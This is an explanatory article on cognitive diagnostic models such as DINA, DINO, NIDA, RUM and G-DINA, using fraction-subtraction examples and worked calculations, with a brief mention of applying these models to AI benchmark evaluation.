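# Cognitive diagnostic models, from student testing to the evaluation of AI systems

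## What does a cognitive diagnostic model try to find out?

Cognitive diagnostic models, also called diagnostic classification models, are statistical models used to infer which of several named skills a person has from their right and wrong answers on a test. The result is a list of the skills the person has and lacks, rather than the score an ordinary test gives. Psychometricians (statisticians who specialize in testing) developed these models for schools, mostly from the early 1980s on.

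Fraction subtraction is the standard example. Suppose that two pupils, Ana and Ben, work through four problems: 6/7 − 4/7, 3/4 − 3/8, 7 3/5 − 4/5, and 3 3/8 − 2 5/6. Ana solves the first two. In the third, she has to take 4/5 from 3/5, but she does not know that she can borrow one from the 7 and turn it into five fifths, so she subtracts the smaller numerator from the larger and writes 7 1/5. She makes the same mistake in the fourth. Ben knows how to borrow and solves the third problem, but he has never learned to find a common denominator. For 3/4 − 3/8, he subtracts 3 from 3 and answers 0, and he fails the fourth problem for the same reason.

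Both pupils score two out of four. A teacher who sees only the totals might send them to the same revision lesson, but whichever lesson the teacher chose, one of them would already have the skill it taught.

To separate Ana from Ben, a diagnostic model needs a few ingredients. An *item* is one test question, with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An *examinee* is whoever or whatever answers the items. A *skill* is a named piece of knowledge or ability that items may require (technical papers say "attribute"), and a *skill profile* lists, for each skill, whether the examinee has it (1) or lacks it (0). The link between items and skills is the *Q-matrix*, a table with one row per item, one column per skill, and a 1 wherever the item requires the skill. For the four problems it looks like this:

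| Item | Subtract numerators | Find a common denominator | Separate whole number from fraction | Borrow from the whole number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6/7 − 4/7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3/4 − 3/8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 3/5 − 4/5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 3/8 − 2 5/6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The entries come from a larger Q-matrix of twenty items and eight skills, which appears in full in *Identifiability of Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnostic Models* (2026).

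Ana's profile, in the order of the columns, is 1, 1, 1, 0, and Ben's is 1, 0, 1, 1. Ben's answers fit no other profile, but Ana's would also fit a pupil who could borrow but could not separate the whole number from the fraction. That pupil would fail the same two problems, because every problem in this short test that requires one of these skills also requires the other. An item such as 3 4/5 − 3 2/5, which requires separating but not borrowing, would distinguish the two profiles.

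Pupils' skills don't fully determine their answers. A pupil with every required skill may miscopy a digit, and a pupil without them may guess the right answer. Inferring skills from answers therefore requires a statistical model, not just a lookup table.

### Profiles as hidden classes

Nobody can observe directly whether Ana knows how to borrow. Statisticians call such an unobserved quantity a *latent variable*, and when it sorts people into groups instead of placing them along a scale, the groups are *latent classes*. Von Davier and Lee (2019), in *Handbook of Diagnostic Classification Models*, set out what the analysis of latent classes assumes. Every examinee belongs to exactly one class, and each class has its own chance of success on each item. Within a class, the answers to different items are independent: once it is known that a pupil cannot borrow, her failure on one borrowing problem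 says nothing more about the next one. The chance of a whole pattern of answers is then

P(x₁, …, x_J) = Σ_c π_c · P(x₁ | c) · P(x₂ | c) · … · P(x_J | c)

where x_j is the score on item j, J is the number of items, and π_c is the share of examinees who belong to class c. In words: multiply the item chances within each class, then add up the classes in proportion to their size.

The classes in a cognitive diagnostic model are the skill profiles. Von Davier and Lee illustrate this with the problems 3 + 4, 4 × 5 and 3 × 3 + 2, which divide children into those who can neither add nor multiply, those who can only add, those who can only multiply, and those who can do both, though they admit the third group is unlikely. Each additional yes-or-no skill doubles the number of groups, so K skills give 2^K possible profiles, which is 16 for four skills and more than a million for twenty.

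Many of these profiles may not occur in any student. In *Exploring the Logic of Tatsuoka's Rule-Space Model for Test Development and Analysis*, Gierl, Leighton and Hunka (2000) break the problem 2 1/2 + 4 2/4 into four skills. Students must be able to add and multiply whole numbers before they can convert a mixed number into an improper fraction, and they need all three skills before they can do the division that reduces the answer. If that ordering is right, only 6 of the 16 profiles can occur.

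The answers themselves can also point to a shorter list. For the twenty-item fraction test, the method in *Learning Attribute Patterns in High-Dimensional Structured Latent Attribute Models* (2019) selected only nine of the 256 possible profiles. Three of the eight skills, including borrowing, divided the pupils among the nine resulting groups in the same way, so a report that listed the three separately would suggest more detail than the data support.

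### The single ability score

The single score has a statistical theory of its own, *item response theory* (IRT), which places examinees on a continuous ability scale. One of its basic forms is the two-parameter model, given here as in Tatsuoka's *Toward an Integration of Item-Response Theory and Cognitive Error Diagnosis* (1987):

P_j(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.7 · a_j · (θ − b_j)))

P_j(θ) is the chance that an examinee with ability θ answers item j correctly. The difficulty b_j is on the same scale as ability, and an examinee whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance. The discrimination a_j sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. An examinee one unit above an item's difficulty has about a 70 percent chance of success if the discrimination is 0.5, 85 percent if it is 1, and 97 percent if it is 2. The 1.7 is a scaling constant, which many papers leave out. If every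 item has the same discrimination, the formula becomes the Rasch model, the simplest member of the family.

Under the Rasch model, Ana and Ben must receive the same ability estimate, because the estimate depends only on the total score. The two-parameter model weights each item by its discrimination, so their estimates could differ a little. That difference would only place one of them higher on the ability scale, and no value of θ indicates that a student cannot borrow.

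A model can fit the data well and still have this limitation. Junker and Sijtsma (2001), in *Cognitive Assessment Models With Few Assumptions*, reanalysed the answers of 417 children in second to fourth grade to nine reasoning tasks. In one task, for instance, a child learned that stick A is shorter than B and B shorter than C, and had to work out how A compares with C. Other tasks used disks of different sizes or clay balls of different weights, and the number of objects varied from three to five. The Rasch model fitted the children's answers well, but a teacher could not use it to find out whether a particular child had trouble reasoning about weight or had trouble when there was a third premise to remember. To distinguish such difficulties, Junker and Sijtsma drew up a Q-matrix with six skills, three for the physical property and three for the load on memory.

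### From wrong rules to skill profiles

The Q-matrix goes back to Kikumi Tatsuoka, who introduced her *rule space* method in 1983 and developed it at the University of Illinois. Her early work focused more on wrong rules that pupils apply consistently than on missing skills. Tatsuoka reports that 2.8 percent of pupils followed a rule of borrowing one from the whole number and adding 10 to the numerator, whatever the denominator. This rule gives the right answer for 4 1/10 − 2 8/10, because one whole is ten tenths, but the wrong answer for 7 3/5 − 4/5. The choice of items was therefore part of the method from the start, since a test whose borrowing items all used tenths would never reveal the mistake.

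Earlier computer programs that looked for such "bugs" were deterministic, so they did not allow for the careless errors that pupils make on top of their systematic ones. *A Probabilistic Model for Diagnosing Misconceptions By The Pattern Classification Approach* (Tatsuoka, 1985) used item response theory to allow for careless errors, with the subtraction of signed numbers as its example.

To apply rule space to fractions, experts first analyse the items and write the Q-matrix. A program then uses the matrix to derive the patterns of right and wrong answers that pupils would produce if they applied a wrong rule, or lacked a skill, with perfect consistency. Tatsuoka arrived at 39 such patterns for the fraction test. Each pattern is plotted as a point whose coordinates are the ability estimate θ and an index of how unusual the answers are. The index rises when a pupil solves hard items and fails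 easy ones. A pupil who fails exactly the items that require borrowing has an estimated ability of 0.09 and an index of −2.26. This pattern is quite typical because those items are mostly the hard ones.

Actual pupils are scattered in ellipses around these points because they make careless errors. The method finds the two ellipses nearest to a pupil and picks the more probable one. A pupil far from every ellipse stays unclassified. Tatsuoka regarded this as an advantage, because such a pupil may be doing something the experts had not thought of.

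She tried this on 535 pupils, most of them in seventh or eighth grade at two schools, who had answered 40 fraction subtraction items. The method classified almost 90 percent of them. But the skills an item requires depend on how the pupil solves it, which matters for every Q-matrix since. Some pupils separate the whole number from the fraction, as in the table above. Others convert everything into improper fractions, so that 7 3/5 − 4/5 becomes 38/5 − 4/5, and never need to borrow. Tatsuoka therefore wrote two Q-matrices for the same test. Pupils who switched between the two approaches remained undiagnosed.

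A shorter version of these data, with 536 pupils and 20 items, became the field's common test case. *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification* (2013) lists the eight skills usually paired with it. Four are in the table above, and the other four are converting a whole number to a fraction, simplifying before subtracting, "column borrowing" to subtract one numerator from the other, and reducing the answer to its simplest form.

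Researchers have shortened the fraction subtraction test in different ways, so two papers that analyse "the fraction data" may not be analysing the same test. *Fraction Subtraction Dataset with Different Subsets of Data and Different Q-Matrices*, part of the documentation for CDM, a package for the statistical language R, includes versions with 15 items and five skills, 12 items and four skills, and 11 items and three skills. Researchers still use the example. *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (2026) uses fraction subtraction, with four skills, to test a way of building Q-matrices with a language model.

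Rule space starts from an ability estimate and adds the diagnosis afterwards. A second line of work started from latent classes. In 1977 George Macready and Mitchell Dayton described models with just two classes, masters and non-masters, in which masters sometimes err and non-masters sometimes guess right. Edward Haertel's 1989 paper treated the case of several skills as a *restricted* latent class model. For each item, the Q-matrix divides the profiles into those that include every required skill and those that lack at least one, and all profiles in the same group have the same probability of success. This restriction makes the approach practical. With 256 profiles and 20 items, Haertel's model has 40 probabilities to estimate from the answers of 536 pupils, whereas a model that gave every profile its own probability for every item would have 5,120.

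Junker and Sijtsma called this model DINA, for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". Under DINA, a pupil who lacks one of the skills a question requires is no more likely to answer it correctly than a pupil who lacks them all. Between 2005 and 2011, researchers published more general models that let skills combine in other ways: Matthias von Davier's general diagnostic model, the log-linear model of Robert Henson, Jonathan Templin and John Willse, and Jimmy de la Torre's G-DINA.

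### What teachers were to do with a profile

Tatsuoka wanted tests to be part of teaching. Once the analysis had found the source of a pupil's errors, the teacher could give it special attention, working on borrowing with Ana and common denominators with Ben. De la Torre and Douglas (2004) use the term "tailored remediation" in *Higher-Order Latent Trait Models for Cognitive Diagnosis*. In their view, the choice between a diagnostic model and an IRT model reflects the purpose of the test. Diagnosis suits formative assessment, which guides further teaching, while a single ability score suits summative assessment, which summarizes what a pupil has achieved.

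A diagnosis might also indicate how much help a pupil needs. In signed-number arithmetic, some wrong rules depart from the correct procedure early and often, while others do so only at a late step. Tatsuoka cites follow-up studies in which pupils with the less serious, late-step errors could correct them after seeing the right answers, or even just "OK" or "NO" after each response. Pupils with the more serious errors presumably need a teacher's help.

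According to Teachers College's profile *Kikumi Tatsuoka*, the College Board, which runs the SAT college admission test in the United States, began using her model to report results for specific skills alongside the usual scores.

Such advice can be no better than the Q-matrix behind it. Gierl and colleagues argue that the validity of the results depends on whether curriculum specialists and test developers have identified the right skills, related them to each other correctly, and written items that measure them. They call this a challenging task and illustrate it with a single sum with two mixed numbers.

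Evaluators of AI models have data of the same form. A benchmark is a fixed set of items, an AI model gets each one right or wrong, and the usual result is a single percentage. Two AI models with the same percentage may fail on different items and for different reasons, as Ana and Ben did. Evaluators turned to cognitive diagnostic models, which were developed for student testing, in the hope of finding those reasons.

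## How does the DINA model turn answers into a skill profile?

Under the DINA model, a pupil's chance of solving an item depends on a single yes-or-no fact: whether the pupil has every skill that the item requires. Psychometricians call this the *ideal response*, because it is the score the pupil would get if nobody ever slipped or guessed. It is a product, usually written η (eta):

η_j = α₁^q_j1 · α₂^q_j2 · … · α_K^q_jK

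Here α_k is 1 if the pupil has skill k and 0 if not, and q_jk is the Q-matrix entry for item j and skill k. A required skill contributes a factor of α_k, so lacking one required skill makes the product 0. A skill that the item does not require has exponent 0, so its factor is 1 whether or not the pupil has it (0⁰ counts as 1 here). For 7 3/5 − 4/5, Ana's product is 1¹ · 1⁰ · 1¹ · 0¹ = 0, because she cannot borrow. Ben's is 1¹ · 0⁰ · 1¹ · 1¹ = 1, because this problem does not require finding common denominators, which he never learned.

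Each item then has two error probabilities. The *slip* s_j is the chance of a wrong answer despite having every required skill, and the *guess* g_j is the chance of a right answer while lacking at least one. The chance of success is

P(x_j = 1 | α) = (1 − s_j)^η_j · g_j^(1 − η_j)

which comes to 1 − s_j when the ideal response is 1 and to g_j when it is 0. An item has only these two numbers, however many skills it requires.

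A pupil with all the required skills should do better than a pupil without them, so 1 − s_j must be larger than g_j. The names "slip" and "guess" are a little misleading. Junker and Sijtsma warn that real slipping and guessing may be the least important reasons an answer differs from the ideal response. The item may be badly worded, the Q-matrix may be wrong, or the pupil may have used another method. If a pupil who cannot borrow solves 7 3/5 − 4/5 with improper fractions, DINA treats the right answer as a guess.

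### A worked example

Suppose a test has three items and covers two skills, A and B. Item 1 requires A, item 2 requires B, and item 3 requires both. Every item has a slip probability of 0.1 and a guess probability of 0.2, and the four possible profiles are equally common. A pupil solves item 1 and fails the other two.

| Profile | Item 1 right | Item 2 wrong | Item 3 wrong | Likelihood | Posterior |
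|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.128 | 17.6% |
| A only | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.576 | 79.0% |
| B only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.016 | 2.2% |
| Both skills | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 1.2% |

The *likelihood* is the chance that a pupil with the given profile would produce exactly these three answers. Since answers are independent within a profile, it is the product of the three numbers to its left. Bayes' rule converts the likelihoods into *posterior* probabilities, the chances of each profile given the answers, by multiplying each likelihood by the size of its class and dividing by the total of these products. The classes here are the same size, so their sizes cancel out, and "A only" gets 0.576 / 0.729, or about 79 percent.

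The probability of a single skill is the sum of the probabilities of the profiles that include it. For skill A that is 79.0 + 1.2, or about 80 percent, and for skill B it is about 3 percent.

Suppose a second pupil fails items 1 and 2 but solves item 3. The score is again one out of three, but the likelihoods are 0.128 for neither skill, 0.016 for A only, 0.016 for B only and 0.009 for both. The probability that the pupil has neither skill is about 76 percent. The probability that they have A, with or without B, is about 15 percent, and the same is true of B. A pupil with both skills would have had to slip on both of the easier items, so a lucky guess on item 3 is a much more likely explanation.

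### Estimating slips, guesses and class sizes

The example took the slips, guesses and class sizes as known, but in a real test they are unknown, and so are the pupils' profiles. If we knew the profiles, we could estimate an item's slip from the share of pupils with the required skills who got it wrong. Bayes' rule would give the profiles if we knew the slips, guesses and class sizes. The *expectation-maximization* (EM) algorithm estimates both by alternating between these two calculations. De la Torre (2009), in *DINA Model and Parameter Estimation*, explains how to do this for DINA.

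It might seem simpler to estimate each pupil's profile together with the slips and guesses. But every new pupil then adds a new unknown profile, and the estimates of the slips and guesses may never settle on the right values, however many pupils take the test. De la Torre instead maximizes the *marginal likelihood*. For each pupil, this averages the likelihood of the answers over all possible profiles, weighted by class size, and it then multiplies the results across pupils. The algorithm looks for the slips and guesses that make this number as large as possible:

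1. Choose starting values for the slips, guesses and class sizes.
2. Use Bayes' rule to compute each pupil's posterior probability for every profile.
3. For each item, add up the pupils' probabilities of having all the required skills. This gives the expected number of pupils who have them, and the remaining pupils are the expected number who lack at least one. Work out the expected number of right answers in each group in the same way.
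4. The new guess is the share of right answers in the group that lacks a skill. The new slip is the share of wrong answers in the group that has them all.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimates stop changing. De la Torre's program stops when no estimate moves by more than 0.0001.

The two pupils from the worked example illustrate one round for item 1, which requires skill A. The first pupil counts as 0.80 of a pupil with the skill and 0.20 of a pupil without it, and the second as 0.15 and 0.85. Together they make 0.95 pupils with the skill and 1.05 without. The first pupil solved the item, so the new guess is 0.20 / 1.05, or 0.19. The second failed it, so the new slip is 0.15 / 0.95, or 0.16. The arithmetic is the same in a real analysis, but with hundreds of pupils.

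De la Torre keeps the class sizes fixed in the basic algorithm but mentions updating them as an option. *GDINA* (Ma and de la Torre, 2020) describes an R package that updates them. The new size of a class is the average of the pupils' posterior probabilities of belonging to it. With the two pupils above, one round of updating would increase the "neither skill" class from 25 percent to 47 percent.

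De la Torre tested the algorithm on simulated answers, where the true values are known. He generated 100 data sets, each with 2,000 examinees, 30 items and five skills, and set every slip and guess to 0.20. The average estimate was 0.20 for every guess and every slip except one slip, which averaged 0.21. Slips were harder to estimate for items that required more skills. Their standard error was about 0.015 for items that required one skill and 0.030 for items that required three. Only an eighth of the simulated examinees had all three skills required by such an item, so there were fewer people from whom to estimate its slip.

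EM may also stop at a solution that fits better than nearby ones but is not the best overall, even though no round makes the fit worse. The usual precaution is to try many sets of starting values. When Ma and de la Torre analysed a 12-item test of elementary probability, they tried 200 random sets and continued from the best.

Step 2 computes a probability for every pupil and every profile, so the number of probabilities doubles with each added skill. With 536 pupils and eight skills, each round needs 536 × 256, or about 137,000 probabilities. With 20 skills, it needs about 562 million. De la Torre writes that estimation can become "painstakingly slow, if not virtually impossible" because the computer runs out of memory. A known order among the skills greatly reduces the number of profiles. If each skill requires the one before it, only K + 1 profiles remain, which is 21 for 20 skills. Without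 such an order, tests with dozens of skills need other methods.

Data are also scarce. Eight skills give 256 possible skill profiles, and fitting the model means estimating the share of pupils with each one. Because the shares must add up to one, only 255 are free to vary. With 536 pupils, there are about two pupils for each share to be estimated.

### One general ability behind the skills

De la Torre and Douglas reduce the number of class sizes by assuming that the skills all depend on one general ability. A pupil who is good at arithmetic in general is more likely to have each of the skills. In the *higher-order DINA model*, the chance of having skill k is

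P(α_k = 1 | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(λ_0k + λ₁ · θ)))

where θ is the general ability, λ_0k reflects how common the skill is, and λ₁ sets how strongly the skills depend on ability. This is an item response model with the skills in the place of the items. Among pupils with the same θ, the model treats the skills as independent. The class sizes then follow from K + 1 numbers, so eight skills need nine numbers instead of 255.

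In the model that Ma and de la Torre fitted to the fraction subtraction test, a pupil of average ability has a 98 percent chance of being able to separate the whole number from the fraction and a 47 percent chance of being able to borrow. For a pupil one standard deviation below the average, the chances are 48 percent and 2 percent. Pupils who can borrow but cannot separate are therefore very rare in this model. Ana's four answers could not rule out that profile, but the higher-order model would make it very unlikely.

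De la Torre and Douglas compared this higher-order model with one that treats the skills as unrelated. The two gave similar slips and guesses for the fraction test, but the higher-order model estimated that 49 percent of pupils could borrow, while the other model estimated 76 percent. For finding a common denominator, the estimates were 60 and 87 percent. The higher-order model fitted much better, with a log Bayes factor (a measure of how strongly the data favour one model over another) of 46. Its estimates of general ability also correlated at 0.96 with those from an ordinary two-parameter IRT model.

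They fitted the model with *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a method that draws long sequences of random values for all the unknowns and averages them. Each sequence of 20,000 draws took about 40 minutes. Ma and de la Torre later fitted a higher-order model to the fraction test with EM in about four seconds on a laptop. Their version replaces the continuous ability scale with a limited number of points. It reduces the number of values to estimate, but it still has to go through all 2^K profiles, which is the main part of the computation.

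### From probabilities to a profile

The posterior is a list of probabilities, but a teacher usually wants a list of skills. There are three common ways to get one.

*Maximum likelihood* (MLE) picks the profile with the highest likelihood and ignores how common each profile is. *Maximum a posteriori* (MAP) takes this into account by picking the profile with the highest posterior probability. *Expected a posteriori* (EAP) calculates the probability of each skill separately and counts the pupil as having the skill if that probability is above a cutoff. De la Torre and Douglas use a cutoff of 0.5.

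MLE, MAP and EAP all give "A only" for the first pupil in the worked example, but they can disagree when the classes differ in size. Suppose that 75 percent of pupils have both skills, 20 percent have neither, 4 percent have only A and 1 percent have only B. The answers are again right, wrong, wrong. The likelihoods have not changed, so MLE still gives "A only". The posterior is 46 percent for neither skill, 41 percent for A only, 12 percent for both and less than 1 percent for B only, so MAP gives "neither skill". But the unrounded probabilities for "A only" and "both" add up to about 54 percent for skill A, so EAP gives "A only".

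The better choice depends on the goal, because MAP has the best chance of getting the whole profile right, while EAP with a cutoff of 0.5 gets the most individual skills right on average. The online handout *An example* summarizes 2011 simulations by Huebner and Wang that found the same trade-off. MLE and MAP got every skill right for more examinees, while EAP got more skills right in total and made fewer severe mistakes. But the simulations used the true slip and guess probabilities, which nobody knows in practice.

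Zhou, Liu and Teng (2024), in *The Choice of Examinee Parameter Estimation Methods in Cognitive Diagnostic Models*, simulated tests with three or five skills and varied the correlation between the skills. MLE most often got the whole profile right when the skills were uncorrelated. MAP and EAP generally did better when the correlation was moderate or high, and Zhou and colleagues recommend them for practical use. This seems sensible, since school skills are usually correlated.

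Sometimes, as with Ana, the answers give no basis for choosing between profiles. If several profiles tie for first place under MLE or MAP, Ma and de la Torre's program picks one at random and reports the tie. A teacher who saw only the profile would not know it was chosen at random.

Class sizes can also produce strange results. In a 2013 paper on skill profiles that a test cannot tell apart, Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying note that analyses of the fraction test often classify pupils who got every item wrong as having most of the skills. All but one of the twenty items require subtracting numerators. If a pupil lacks that skill, failing those items provides no evidence about the other skills, so the model estimates them from how common they are among pupils in general.

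Choosing a cutoff also means deciding which mistakes matter more. A cutoff of 0.5 treats a missed lesson and an unnecessary lesson as equally bad. If a teacher thought missing a needed lesson was four times as bad as sitting through an unnecessary one, the cutoff that minimizes expected harm would be 0.8. The first pupil in the worked example, at 80.2 percent, would then only just count as having skill A, but the report would show the same 1 as for a pupil at 99 percent.

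### Slips and guesses in the fraction test

De la Torre fitted DINA to 15 of the fraction items with a list of five skills: subtracting basic fractions, simplifying, separating the whole number from the fraction, borrowing, and converting a whole number to a fraction. These are some of the results:

| Problem | Required skills | Guess | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6/7 − 4/7 | Subtract | 0.13 | 0.04 |
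| 3/4 − 3/8 | Subtract | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 3 7/8 − 2 | Separate | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 3 4/5 − 3 2/5 | Subtract, separate | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 7 3/5 − 4/5 | Subtract, separate, borrow | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 4 1/3 − 1 5/3 | Subtract, simplify, separate, borrow | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 4 − 1 4/3 | All five | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The model separates the pupils well on the problem 7 3/5 − 4/5. Those with all three skills solve it 87 percent of the time, and the others about 3 percent of the time.

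The slip of 0.28 for 3/4 − 3/8 is probably high mainly because the list of five skills omits finding a common denominator, not because pupils are careless. A pupil like Ben, who can subtract fractions only when the denominators match, therefore appears to slip. In de la Torre and Douglas's analysis of the longer test, where the Q-matrix includes that skill, the slip for the same problem is only 0.04.

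That analysis covered 20 items and eight skills. The guesses ranged from 0.00 to 0.44, with 17 of the 20 below 0.20, and the slips ranged from 0.04 to 0.33, with 16 at or below 0.20. The problem that both Ana and Ben failed, 3 3/8 − 2 5/6, has the highest slip, so even pupils with every skill it requires get it wrong a third of the time. The highest guess is for 2/3 − 2/3. As de la Torre and Douglas point out, pupils can answer it without knowing how to subtract fractions if they know that a number minus itself is zero.

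De la Torre and Douglas report 2,144 examinees for this test, while Ma and de la Torre use the version with 536. Their guessing estimates differ by at most 0.04 and their slip estimates by at most 0.01. Since 2,144 is exactly four times 536, the larger file may contain every examinee four times. That would not change the estimates, but it would make their standard errors about half as large as they should be.

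De la Torre and Douglas simulated 25 new data sets from their fitted values to find out how well such a test can classify pupils. The share of correct classifications ranged from 78 percent for column borrowing to 98 percent for reducing answers to simplest form, and was 95 percent for ordinary borrowing. The simulated pupils followed the DINA model exactly and the Q-matrix was correct by design, so these figures are probably higher than they would be in a real classroom.

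## How do the related models combine skills differently?

Under DINA, a pupil who has one of an item's two required skills does no better than a pupil who has neither. That is plausible for some items but not for others, so psychometricians have proposed several other rules. Suppose that an item requires skills A and B, that pupils with neither skill solve it 20 percent of the time, and that pupils with both solve it 90 percent of the time. The models then disagree mainly about the pupils who have just one of the skills. (The NIDA row starts from round numbers for each skill, so its figure for pupils with neither is 16 percent, close to 20 but not equal to it.)

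| Model | Neither skill | A only | B only | Both skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINA | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| NIDA | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Reduced RUM | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Additive model | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Compensatory RUM | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| DINO | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The choice of model can change a diagnosis. In the three-item test from the worked example, item 1 requires skill A, item 2 requires skill B and item 3 requires both. Suppose a fourth item also requires both, and a pupil solves every item except item 2. If the four skill profiles are equally common, the probability that this pupil has skill B is 68 percent under DINA, 26 percent under the additive model and 13 percent under DINO. Under DINA, a pupil without B would have had to guess items 3 and 4 correctly, so a slip on item 2 is more likely. Under DINO, skill A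 is enough for items 3 and 4, and the failure on item 2 is strong evidence that the pupil lacks B.

### Any skill instead of every skill

DINO stands for "deterministic input, noisy 'or' gate". Its ideal response, usually written ω (omega), is 1 if the examinee has at least one of the required skills:

ω_j = 1 − (1 − α₁)^q_j1 · (1 − α₂)^q_j2 · … · (1 − α_K)^q_jK

The product equals 1 only if every required skill is missing. Slips and guesses then work as in DINA.

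Jonathan Templin and Robert Henson introduced DINO in 2006 for psychological disorders, with pathological gambling as their example. In that example, ten diagnostic criteria replace the skills, and agreeing with a questionnaire statement replaces a right answer. Someone might agree with a statement about borrowing money because they borrow to win back earlier losses or because they borrow to pay off gambling debts, and either reason is enough. Henson, Templin and Willse (2009), in *Defining a Family of Cognitive Diagnosis Models Using Log-Linear Models*, suggest that DINO could also suit school problems that pupils can solve by two methods, each with its own skill.

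DINA and DINO each turn into the other if a researcher records which skills people lack instead of which they have, and scores a wrong answer as 1 and a right answer as 0. For the DINO item in the table, the chance of a 1 is then 0.8 for people who lack both skills and 0.1 for everyone else, which makes it a DINA item with a guess of 0.1 and a slip of 0.2. *A Proof of the Duality of the DINA Model and the DINO Model* (Köhn and Chiu, 2016) shows that this holds in general, so a mathematical result about one model carries over to the other.

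### Noise in each skill

In DINA, slips and guesses belong to the item. The NIDA model ("noisy inputs, deterministic 'and' gate"), which Junker and Sijtsma describe alongside DINA, attaches them to the skills. A pupil who has skill k applies it correctly with probability 1 − s_k, and a pupil who lacks it gets that step right anyway with probability g_k. The answer is right only if every step is right, so the chance of success is the product, over all the required skills, of

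(1 − s_k)^α_k · g_k^(1 − α_k)

In the table, a step succeeds with probability 0.95 if the pupil has the skill and 0.40 if not. The chance that both steps succeed is therefore 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 with neither skill, 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 with one, and 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 with both.

This suits tasks with several steps that can go wrong separately. In Junker and Sijtsma's Q-matrix for children's reasoning, a task with three sticks requires two skills, while one with five sticks requires four because the child must keep two more premises in mind. With the numbers above, a child with all the skills would solve the three-stick task 90 percent of the time and the five-stick task 81 percent.

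NIDA needs only two numbers per skill, however many items the test has, but it must give two items that require the same skills the same chance of success. It therefore cannot reproduce a difference found in the five-skill analysis of the fraction test, where 6/7 − 4/7 and 3/4 − 3/8 both required only subtraction, but pupils with that skill solved the first 96 percent of the time and the second 72 percent.

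The *reduced reparameterized unified model*, or reduced RUM, which Sarah Hartz described in 2002, allows each item its own numbers. It starts from π_j, the chance of success with every required skill, and multiplies it by a factor r_jk between 0 and 1 for each required skill k that is missing:

P(x_j = 1 | α) = π_j · r_j1^(q_j1(1 − α₁)) · … · r_jK^(q_jK(1 − α_K))

With π = 0.90 and both factors equal to 0.47, the chance falls to 0.42 when one skill is missing and to 0.20 when both are. The factors can also differ. If they are 0.30 for A and 0.74 for B, a pupil with only A has a chance of 0.67 and a pupil with only B has a chance of 0.27, while the chances for pupils with both skills or neither stay the same. This makes the model useful when one skill is central to a problem and another only helps. Von Davier and Lee's handbook includes an application to learning spatial rotation. The full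 version of the model adds a continuous ability to allow for skills missing from the Q-matrix.

### Skills that add up

In the additive model, each skill raises the chance of success by a fixed amount:

P(x_j = 1 | α) = δ_0 + δ_A · α_A + δ_B · α_B

For the item in the table, δ_0 is 0.20 and each skill adds 0.35. The *compensatory RUM* instead adds to the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Adding to the logarithm multiplies the odds. The odds are 0.25 with neither skill and 9 with both, 36 times as much, so each skill multiplies them by 6. With one skill, the odds are 1.5, or a 60 percent chance of success.

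Such models suit reading in a foreign language, where one skill can partly make up for another. A reader who does not know a word may still work out its meaning from the grammar of the sentence.

In the everyday sense, DINO is compensatory too, because having skill A makes up entirely for lacking skill B. Henson and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which each skill's effect on the log-odds must not depend on the person's other skills. DINO doesn't meet this definition, because B helps only people who lack A.

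### Main effects and interactions

By 2011 there were so many models that it was unclear how they were related, as de la Torre (2011) points out in *The Generalized DINA Model Framework*. His solution, G-DINA, gives every combination of an item's required skills its own chance of success. For two skills, the formula is

P(x_j = 1 | α) = δ_0 + δ_A · α_A + δ_B · α_B + δ_AB · α_A · α_B

The intercept δ_0 is the chance of a correct answer with neither skill. The *main effects* δ_A and δ_B are what each skill adds on its own, and the *interaction* δ_AB is what having both adds beyond the two main effects. The log-linear model of Henson and colleagues has the same four terms but adds them on the log-odds scale. Any four probabilities between 0 and 1 can be written in either form, so the two models are equivalent if all the terms are kept.

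The simpler models result from setting some terms to zero or tying them together. Henson and colleagues illustrate this with an item that has the same chances of 0.20 and 0.90 as the one in the table:

| Model | Main effect of each skill (probability) | Interaction (probability) | Main effect of each skill (log-odds) | Interaction (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINA | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 3.58 |
| Reduced RUM | 0.22 | 0.25 | 1.08 | 1.42 |
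| Additive model | 0.35 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.41 |
| Compensatory RUM | 0.40 | −0.10 | 1.79 | 0 |
| DINO | 0.70 | −0.70 | 3.58 | −3.58 |

With two required skills, DINA has only the intercept and the interaction. In DINO, the interaction is negative and cancels one of the main effects, so the second skill adds nothing. With three required skills, DINA has only the intercept and the three-way interaction, while DINO has positive main effects, negative interactions between pairs, and a positive interaction among all three.

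Whether two skills interact in a model depends on the scale. The additive model has no interaction on the probability scale but a small positive one on the log-odds scale, and the reduced RUM has none on the log-probability scale, as the online notes *G-DINA model* show. Since Henson and colleagues define conjunctive models by positive interactions on the log-odds scale, even the additive model would count as slightly conjunctive. A positive interaction in one analysis is therefore weak evidence that pupils need the skills together.

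The general models also allow rules that have no name. For example, an item might have small main effects and a large interaction, so that one skill helps a little but a good chance of success requires both. Henson and colleagues require only that learning another skill never lowers the chance of success. Neural cognitive diagnosis goes further by using a neural network to learn how skills combine.

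### Rewriting DINA as a compensatory model

Von Davier's *general diagnostic model* covers a wider range of data, because skills can have several levels or lie on a continuous scale, and items can award partial credit. According to von Davier and Lee's handbook, the software for this model analysed the 2015 and 2018 data from PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds' skills. In its basic form, the model is compensatory. It gives each skill a weight and, on the log-odds scale, adds the weights of the skills a person has, with no interactions between skills.

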